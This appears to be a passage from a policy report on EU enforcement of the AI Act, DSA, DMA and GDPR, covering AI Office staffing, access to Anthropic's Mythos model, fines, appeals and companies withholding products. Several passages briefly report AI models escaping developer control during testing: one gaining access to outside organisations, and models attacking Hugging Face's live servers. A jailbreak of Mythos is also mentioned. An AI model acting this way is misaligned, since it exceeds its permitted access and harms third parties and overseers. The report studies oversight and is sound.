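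The Commission did not name the recipients, and their replies are not public. Such requests come before any formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). But the Commission's language became sharper. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

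Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case concerns a model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these inadequate and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether those requests belonged to the August round, or whether the Commission has opened formal proceedings. But the law intends formal requests to follow when voluntary disclosure is insufficient, and a year earlier the office could only have asked for voluntary disclosure again.

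### Whether the powers cover a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence in the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though this does not include testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers have argued that the exemption covers the summer's incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that experts have reached no clear consensus about unreleased models.

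The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a duty to prevent loss of control would be of little use if it began only at release. But the wording of the exemption supports the companies' reading, and a court may be reluctant to narrow the exemption without clearer words from the legislature.

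Whether a company can describe a test as pre-market could depend on the facts of the incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could hardly call the test pre-market. A test that ends on another company's live servers also looks less like laboratory work. Commission guidelines further limit this defence by treating a model that a company uses only internally as on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

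The dispute over an experimental model's status matters less for requests for information than for a recall, because either way the AI Office can ask how the company secures and tests the models it sells. The answers will often describe the same test environment used for the experimental model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether the companies have kept their promises under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Signatories promise to report serious incidents and to reassess risks after them.

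### The people who use the powers

Reports in the last week of July gave two figures for the AI Office's enforcement staff. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, while McNeil writes of an "additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring companies. The figures probably describe different groups. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units, one for compliance and one for the safety of advanced models, have 71 people together, and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. The 36 would then be about half of the existing staff, and the 38 may be the planned recruits, reported as if they had already arrived. The Commission has not published a breakdown that shows whether this is correct.

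In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On any of these counts, a few dozen people supervise all the developers that offer the most advanced models in the EU.

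The AI Office is recruiting for skills it lacks. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists openings for people who can test models for dangerous abilities, attack their safeguards, secure their weights, or assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, as well as for lawyers and paralegals to run the cases. The terms are not very attractive, since contracts last one year at first and six years at most, and the posts depend on the 2027 budget. Only EU citizens may apply, so an experienced British or American evaluator is ineligible.

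Recruitment had already been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had hired some well-regarded researchers, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, but had yet to appoint a lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. By the end of July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

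The British institute has almost the opposite strengths to the AI Office. It has no legal power to compel companies to do anything, but The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and can pay above standard government rates. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. Companies give it access because it finds things they want to know. The AI Office can now demand access, but inexperienced evaluators may miss important problems even with full access.

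### Mythos, April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 large US companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations. Anthropic said that a model so good at finding vulnerabilities could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, so defenders should have time to repair their software first.

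The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos that month. It was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. European bodies had no comparable access. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies that POLITICO asked, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

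Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by mid-May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to the model. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its own cybersecurity model to the AI Office and to European businesses and governments. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and the least bureaucracy, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". This was his interpretation, not a statement by the company. The White House also opposed wider access at the time, citing security.

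Anthropic then changed course. Over the last weekend of May, it told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described this as the first time any EU agency had been given access.

On 12 June, before ENISA could begin, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud servers, so it switched both models off worldwide. It objected that the jailbreak had unlocked only one cybersecurity ability in one instance and did not justify such a broad order. According to The Next Web's *Brussels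 held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

The Commission now had to negotiate with Washington as well as with Anthropic. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but at first only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had not yet led to access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). This contradicts reports in June that the order had cut off the agency when it was already using the model.

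On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA finally had access to Mythos 5, as well as to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA may use Mythos only for defence and did not receive the newer version, 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said that the British institute had not received 5.1 either.

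### Why access took five months

European politicians tended to blame either Anthropic or Washington. Each was responsible for part of the delay, and so was the EU.

| Period in 2026 | Main obstacles | Could the AI Office have compelled access? |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Anthropic's choice of testers; White House opposition | No, the power was not yet in force |
| 12 to 30 June | US export order | No, and Anthropic had switched the models off |
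| July | Mythos 5 limited to approved US organisations; talks over ENISA's terms | No, the power was not yet in force |
| August to 10 September | Talks over ENISA's terms | Perhaps, but for its own evaluation and not for ENISA |

Anthropic's choice best explains who got access in the spring. Britain got the model in April without any power to demand it, so the lack of a legal power cannot fully explain why Europe had to wait. The company had already worked with the British institute and knew what its testers could do. Anthropic had also signed the EU's code of practice, so general hostility to European oversight is an unlikely motive. Its caution was defensible, since the model or its findings could leak from any additional organisation with access. But it left European banks and hospitals waiting while large American banks tested their defences. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen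 on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI needs only computing power to find a way to exploit one.

The EU had created the gap in its legal powers itself, by making the duties for general-purpose models apply a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the Scientific Panel's alerts in the meantime. Yet at the end of July 2026, the Commission still described the panel's first meeting as recent. Even with full powers in April, the AI Office might have failed, because Anthropic could have argued that the Act did not cover a model it had not released in Europe. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was unavailable in the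 EU but was used to hack systems there.

Europe also lacked a suitable place to test such a model. The Commission and ENISA are developing a secure testing platform with the EU's Joint Research Centre, due by the end of 2026. The lack of a platform probably mattered less than the other causes, because a company can keep a model on its own servers and let an evaluator use it remotely. Anthropic also never publicly gave missing facilities as its reason.

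US control is the obstacle the EU can do least about. While the June order applied, Anthropic could not have obeyed a European demand for access without breaking American law. If the AI Office's powers had been in force, it could have fined the company for refusing, but a fine would not have given it access to the model. Article 101 also allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, and Anthropic would have argued that it had no choice.

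ENISA can use Mythos to look for weaknesses in European software, on terms that Anthropic agreed to, but this access is not an evaluation under the AI Act. ENISA has no power to decide whether Anthropic has assessed the model's risks properly or protected its weights. The AI Office would conduct an evaluation under Article 92, which could cover loss of control and biological risks as well as hacking, and could lead to an order or a fine. ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff, so its experience may help the AI Office decide what to test.

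### Outside researchers and platform data

The DSA also gives outside researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. These researchers often find problems before regulators do, as AI Forensics did when it counted the pictures Grok was posting on X.

The right has two parts. The first covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts, and researchers apply for it directly to the company. Academics and researchers at non-profit groups can apply if they are studying systemic risks in the EU. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure.

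Access to internal data, such as how a recommendation system ranked certain posts, takes longer. A researcher from a recognised research organisation applies to the digital services coordinator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland for US companies. The coordinator checks the project and the applicant, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. This procedure has operated only since 29 October 2025, so there is little experience to judge it by.

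The older right to public data has worked poorly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made applying so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. Courts can help, but not always in time. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International data about that month's German election. X contested the order, and the dispute continued long after the vote.

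Platforms have a real privacy concern about sharing data with researchers. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. Vetting researchers addresses much of this concern for internal data. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold view counts that any visitor to the site can see.

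The DSA's right to request data covers platforms but not models, which is its main limit for AI. A researcher can ask X for data about the pictures Grok posted publicly, but cannot use the DSA to ask xAI for the safety tests it ran beforehand. The AI Act gives outside researchers no equivalent right. Unless the AI Office appoints them for an evaluation, they can study the inside of a closed model only if its developer lets them.

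## Setting a penalty and a remedy that take effect

An authority that has proved a breach can fine the company, order it to change the product or, in serious cases, take the product off the market. European law allows very large fines, but most are much smaller, and authorities have yet to collect some of the largest. Officials therefore have to consider how the company might appeal and how they will collect the fine before setting the amount.

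### The maximum fines

All four European laws set the maximum penalty as a share of the company's worldwide turnover (annual revenue). Where a law also gives a sum in euros, the higher of the two applies to a large company. The AI Act rows below draw on Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, which reproduces the Act's penalties, on the European Commission's *Article 101*, and on the AI Omnibus as published on EUR-Lex.

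| Law and breach | Share of turnover | Sum in euros | Extra penalty for each day of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% | €35 million | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, if the AI Office supervises the system |
| AI Act, other duties for AI systems | 3% | €15 million | The same |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% | €15 million | No rate set |
| DSA | 6% | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
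| DMA | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| GDPR, serious breaches | 4% | €20 million | None at EU level |
| GDPR, lesser breaches | 2% | €10 million | None at EU level |

Fines capped at a percentage of turnover work less well against a young AI developer than against a mature company. Article 101 of the AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so a provider whose revenue triples in a year faces a ceiling based on the earlier, smaller figure. A provider with little revenue faces a ceiling of €15 million, even if investors value it at billions.

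### From the ceiling to an actual amount

The AI Act contains no formula for calculating fines. When fining a model provider, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The provider can reply before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

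Data protection authorities follow a more detailed method, which the European Data Protection Board adopted in 2023. They first rate how serious the breach is, which sets the starting amount of the fine. This is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. If the maximum is 4% of turnover, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a starting amount of €80 million to €160 million for a medium breach. The authority then raises or lowers the figure depending on whether the company acted deliberately, cooperated or had broken the rules before. Two authorities could still reach very different fines for the same serious breach.

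The AI Office's power to fine model providers is so new that the best guides to how the office is likely to use it are two Commission decisions under other laws.

| | X, under the DSA | Google, under the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 18 December 2023 | 25 March 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 19 March 2025 |
| Decision | 5 December 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
| Time from opening to decision | Just under 24 months | 28 months |
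| Fine | €120 million | €890 million |
| Share of annual revenue | About 5% of X's own | About 0.25% of Alphabet's |

### X and the blue checkmark

The Commission fined X a separate amount for each of three breaches, according to *European Commission hits Elon Musk's social network X with €120 million fine* (Armangau, 2025). X's blue checkmark had once been a free sign of an official account, but anyone could now buy it for €7 a month, which the Commission considered deceptive (€45 million). X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data (€40 million), partly through terms that banned them from collecting it with software, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). X's public register of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable (€35 million).

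X is a private company with estimated annual revenue of about $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so the fine is roughly 5% of its revenue. Armangau describes the fine as well below the DSA's ceiling of 6% of turnover, which is probably right only if turnover includes Musk's other companies. The decision treats Musk, X and the holding company of xAI as a single economic unit, and the ceiling could change by billions depending on which companies that unit includes.

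The decision gave X 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. X offered changes to the checkmark in March 2026, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026). In July the Commission accepted the plan for advertising and research data. X promised a faster advertising register with better search and more information about each ad. It also promised researchers quicker, free access to data, and new terms that let eligible researchers collect public data with software.

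The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the board of national DSA regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit arrangements were weak. The Commission accepted it anyway, with clarifications. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out, more than three years after the case began.

X's companies, xAI's holding company and Musk himself have challenged the decision at the EU's General Court (heise online, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). The holding company makes eight arguments, including that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed, ignored the novelty of the alleged breaches, and fined the holding company for a period before it existed (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department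 applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the decision in court.

### Google Search and Google Play

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes the two decisions behind Google's fine. The Commission imposed €460 million because Google Search gave Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than competitors'. It imposed another €430 million because Google Play stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, a practice known as anti-steering. Google could charge developers a fee for bringing them new customers, but the Commission found that it charged too much for too long.

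Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the EU's $1 billion fine on Google equals less than a day's revenue. The maximum fine for each decision was roughly €36 billion. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* that President Trump had nevertheless threatened retaliation.

Before the decision, Google tested new ways of showing its shopping, hotel and flight results and changed its terms for developers. The Commission called the search changes "substantial progress" but still ordered Google to end both breaches within 60 days. The Commission and Google are also discussing how to apply the search decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. If those answers favour Google's services in the same way, changes to the old results page will matter less each year.

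Google objects that the search changes make the product worse. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports Google's claim that removing its richer results coincided with far fewer bookings and lost tourism revenue. Google also argues that sending Google Play users outside the store lets developers avoid its safety checks. These harms are real if Google has measured them correctly, but it has an obvious interest in what the figures show.

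It is unclear whether Google has appealed against the fines. The appeal it announced on 29 September concerns two other DMA orders, which carried no fine.

### Whether breaking the rule still pays

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected cost is greater than the gain from the breach. This cost is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, reduced somewhat because the company pays later.

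Suppose a provider of a general-purpose model has a turnover of €20 billion and saves €100 million a year by skipping safety work that the AI Act requires. It does this for three years, until the AI Office makes it comply. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Assume the likely fine is €200 million, or 1% of turnover, which is between the Google and X fines as a share of revenue. Assume also that the office has a 50% chance of detecting and proving the breach, that the company would pay the fine four years after the breach begins, and that it discounts future money by 8% a year.

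Expected fine: 0.5 × €200 million / 1.08⁴ ≈ €74 million

Gain: €100 million × (1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³) ≈ €258 million

Breaking the rule leaves the company €184 million better off. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Gain | Expected fine | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €258 million | €74 million | €184 million better off |
| Payment four years later | €258 million | €54 million | €204 million better off |
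| Chance of a fine rises to 80% | €258 million | €118 million | €140 million better off |
| Fine at the €600 million ceiling | €258 million | €221 million | €37 million better off |
| Breach stopped after one year | €93 million | €74 million | €19 million better off |
| Breach stopped after one year, and 80% chance | €93 million | €118 million | €25 million worse off |

On these figures, even the maximum fine would not deter the company, and stopping the breach after one year would do slightly more to deter it than tripling the fine. Late payment matters less than people tend to assume, and less than a late decision, which lets the company keep saving money while the case continues.

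Everything in this example except the ceiling is an assumption, and the result depends most on the gain. If skipping the work saved only €20 million a year, the gain would be about €52 million and a €200 million fine would be enough. An official should therefore estimate the gain before choosing a fine, and can ask the company for its budgets and forecasts to help. The example also assumes the same fine for a one-year breach as for a three-year breach, although a shorter breach should normally bring a smaller fine.

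It also leaves out other costs of breaking the law, such as legal fees, lost customers and claims for damages. Competitors began preparing such claims after the Google decision, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). If enough of these claims succeed, they could cost Google more than the fine.

### Appeals and payment

An appeal can take much longer than the investigation. The Commission fined Google in 2018 for the conditions it attached to the Android operating system. *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in July 2026. The Commission had opened the case more than 11 years earlier.

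While its appeal is pending, a company fined by the Commission must either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that X has paid, but also that it met "one of two options", payment or a guarantee. Alaphilippe writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission would not tell his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, which one X had chosen. Either way, if the Commission wins, it should not have to chase X for the money.

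In Ireland, a data protection fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list last updated in April 2026, shows about €20 million collected out of €4.04 billion, or 0.5%, and most of that came from one €17 million fine on Meta. Fines under appeal by Meta's companies, TikTok and LinkedIn make up more than 99% of the €4.04 billion. The regulator imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 but had collected only €125,000 of it by January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The regulator's list shows that a public education board in Dublin paid the €125,000.

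The 0.5% is a poor measure of whether the companies will eventually pay, because most of the cases are still in court. The High Court gave judgment on TikTok's appeal on 3 June, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, so the company's entry may already be out of date. But some of the appeals date from 2021, and the companies have had the use of the money since then. If Ireland required a guarantee, as the Commission does, it could secure the fines without removing the right to appeal.

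### Clearview AI and fines that nobody can collect

Fines are hard to enforce against a company with nothing in Europe to seize, such as the US face-search company Clearview AI. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France imposed a further €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the first decision. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. US courts generally refuse to enforce other governments' penalties, so the European authorities cannot simply ask them to collect the money.

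European regulators and campaigners have other ways to put pressure on Clearview. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, which made the product riskier for European customers. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations not to use Clearview and said it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face arrest when travelling in Europe if prosecutors pursued the case.

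The largest AI companies differ from Clearview because they have European subsidiaries, bank accounts and paying customers. The Clearview problem is more likely to recur with small operators, such as the anonymous owners of nudification websites. The AI Act requires a model provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, which gives the AI Office a contact but no assets to seize.

### What the slow procedure protects

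Officials defend the length of these cases as necessary to win in court. An EU official told Armangau that the X case took two years mainly because the Commission expected a lawsuit and wanted a strong case. Respecting companies' rights also takes time. Google, for example, examined all the documents in both investigation files and replied in writing before the Commission decided.

Courts have annulled decisions when an authority neglected these steps. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper records of interviews that might have helped the company's defence. Careful decisions are more likely to survive. The courts upheld the Android decision and reduced the fine only from €4.3 billion to €4.1 billion.

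Rights of defence explain only part of the delay. The Commission opened DMA cases against Apple, Meta and Google on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million after 13 months, but took 28 months to fine Google. In both the X and Google cases, more time passed after the Commission set out its case in written preliminary findings than before. Reading a file and replying to it can take months, but probably not the 16 or 17 that passed in these cases.

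Rights of defence do not justify secrecy after a decision either. Alaphilippe complains that the Commission did not publish its full decision against X, which became public in January 2026 only because the US House of Representatives released it. The Commission argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. But it can remove trade secrets from a decision before publishing it, and other platforms could have learned from the rest what the DSA requires of them.

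### Changing the product without waiting for a fine

An order to change a product can be more useful than a fine because it governs the company's future conduct. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competitors' AI services the same access to Android features as its own Gemini, and to share search data with other search engines (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)). The Commission did not have to prove a breach first, and the process took about six months, compared with 28 months for the fines announced a week later.

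Google appealed against these orders, citing privacy (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*), and warned of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Google has a point about reversibility, because the Commission can repay a fine with interest if a court annuls it, but nobody can reliably recall data that competitors have already copied. Product orders also need staff who can check after each update that the company has made the change and not undone it.

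The AI Omnibus gives the AI Office similar tools for the systems it supervises. The office can order a company to change something by a deadline or make the company's promises legally binding, and it can recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. If the company misses the deadline, the daily penalties begin. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. Unlike a single fine, the total grows with each day of delay, and at that rate it would exceed the €200 million fine in the earlier example after 73 days.

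**Interim measures.** An authority can also order a company to stop a practice before an investigation ends if waiting would cause serious harm. Sometimes the threat of such an order is enough. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within two days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back.

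In December 2025, about five months after opening its case, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have banned competing AI chatbots from WhatsApp. Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban. The order came before most of the harm had occurred, which mattered because customers who switched to Meta's assistant might not have returned to a competitor.

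Interim measures carry a higher risk of error because the authority acts on incomplete evidence and may stop something lawful. They suit cases like these, where the company can easily restart the product if the authority was wrong. In the deterrence example, an order after one year removed almost two-thirds of the gain.

### Removal from the market: Brazil and X

Removal is the strongest measure. The DSA allows it only if a platform persists in a breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening people's lives or safety. The Commission can then ask the national regulator to seek a court order blocking access for four weeks, which the court may extend. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw an AI system after notifying the national authority for that market.

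Brazil has tried blocking on a large scale. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X called the orders censorship, refused to obey some of them, and closed its Brazilian office in August, saying Moraes had threatened its representative with arrest. Brazilian law requires such a company to have a legal representative in the country, so on 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint one. Two days later he ordered internet providers to block the site.

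X gave in within about three weeks, and no European penalty against it has worked as quickly. The company appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, or roughly $5 million. Moraes restored the service on 8 October, after 39 days.

The block mostly harmed people who had done nothing wrong. More than 20 million Brazilians lost access to X, including journalists and small businesses that had built an audience there, and the block covered the last weeks of the campaign for municipal elections. Anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) to get round it risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. Moraes also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their app stores, but withdrew that part of the order within hours. Some users moved to competitors, and Bluesky said it had gained more than two million users within days.

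Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk controls through SpaceX, and had money taken from them to pay X's fines. Starlink objected that it was a separate company and had no part in the dispute. The seizure helped Brazil collect from a company that had closed its local office, but it worked only because another of Musk's businesses had customers and money in the country.

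## Anticipating how a company will change its products and lobby

A company can also withhold a product from the market without waiting for a court. In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, its new assistant, would not come to iPhones in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Before enforcing a rule, officials should estimate how the company will respond, because some responses give Europeans a better product and others leave them with no product or a weaker law.

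### The four options

A company that faces a costly European rule can follow it everywhere, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it extended the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide. Or it can follow the rule only in Europe, as Meta has done since August 2023 by letting EU users of Facebook and Instagram see some content without personalised ranking, a choice the DSA requires. A company can also withhold or delay the product in Europe, or try to change the rule through lobbying, lawsuits or its own government.

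Companies often combine these options. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple first proposed an EU-only version that would have limited the data assistants could reach. When the Commission refused, Apple withheld the product. It had been campaigning against the DMA since at least the previous year.

The choice depends partly on how much revenue the company loses by waiting. A company that sells subscriptions to an AI assistant loses European revenue every month it delays its launch there. Siri AI comes free with the phone, so Apple loses only the sales to people who would have bought an iPhone for it. A long delay therefore costs Apple less than it would cost OpenAI.

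### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires them to. For example, the EU required USB-C charging ports on new phones from the end of 2024, and Apple put them on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The market must be too valuable for companies to leave, and the regulator must have the skill and power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, so that a company that meets them also meets the others. They must apply to something that cannot move away to avoid them, which is usually true of consumers but not of capital. Finally, making separate versions of a product for different markets must cost more than making a single version for all of them.

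| Condition | A general-purpose AI model | A social media feature |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable market | Holds, with about 450 million people, but less so for a company short of computing power that can sell elsewhere | Holds, although a European user earns Meta much less than an American one |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly: full powers since August 2026, but only a few dozen specialists | Partly: large fines, but cases take years |
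| Strictest rules | Mostly, though China is stricter on political content | Mostly, though the US government objects to some of them as censorship |
| Target cannot move | Holds for users, but the company can launch elsewhere first | The same |
| Separate versions cost too much | Holds for training, fails for filters and functions | Usually fails |

The last condition matters most for AI. Training one of the most capable models is so expensive that developers are unlikely to train a second one just for Europe. If the AI Act leads a provider to change its training data or test a model for biological risks, American customers get the same model. But a provider can cheaply add a filter or switch off a function by country, as X did when it limited Grok's image editing. Apple has even divided its product by device. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), it promised Europeans Siri AI on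 the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated under the DMA.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would spread in this way, especially through the high-risk systems of large US companies. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so nobody can yet say whether they were right. Anthropic's worldwide usage policy seems to borrow from the Act, which is slight evidence for their prediction.

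The EU's market size is also easy to overstate. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* puts Europe at nearly 27% of Apple's sales, but Apple's accounts include Britain, India, the Middle East and Africa under Europe, so the EU's share is smaller.

In 2026 the legal scholar Kai Purnhagen and the economist Justus Wesseler described how the process can reverse, which they call the Icarus effect. If compliance is expensive and other markets are attractive enough, companies leave, which weakens the market power that made others comply. Purnhagen and Wesseler studied rules on deforestation and product design. For AI, the best available evidence is what companies have already kept out of Europe.

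### AI products that came late or not at all

| Product | US launch | Reason given | EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator (GDPR) | July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | The same regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' posts (GDPR) | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | Extra outside review in some places; no law named | October 2024 |
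| Meta's Llama models that read images | September 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Licence still excluded EU users in April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | October 2024 | DMA | April 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | No law named | February 2025 |
| Apple's Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | DMA | December 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhone | September 2026 | DMA | Not before 2027, according to Bloomberg |

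Six of these eight products reached the EU, five of them within about five months. These are the best-known cases, not a representative sample, but they suggest that an official who hears that a product will never come to Europe should expect it to arrive late.

The companies named the GDPR and the DMA as obstacles, and both laws already imposed duties when the products launched. None clearly named the AI Act, although Meta's complaint about regulation in general may have included it. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which some commentators linked to OpenAI's voice delay, did not apply until February 2025, after the product had arrived.

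A company may delay a product launch without being in conflict with a regulator. Google had planned to bring Bard to the EU in June 2023, but the Irish regulator said it had not received the assessment it needed. Google satisfied the regulator by answering its questions and adding information and controls for users, and launched Bard in the EU a month later.

Meta AI is a harder case to interpret. In June 2024 Meta said that without training on Europeans' public posts it could offer them only a second-rate assistant, so it would not launch one. Nine months later it launched a text-only version not trained on EU users' data, so the missing data had not made a launch impossible. It began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after the Irish regulator had reviewed its plans and a German court had refused to stop it. Meta may have been pressing the regulator, or it may have decided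 to stop waiting while competitors gained European users.

### The dispute over Siri AI

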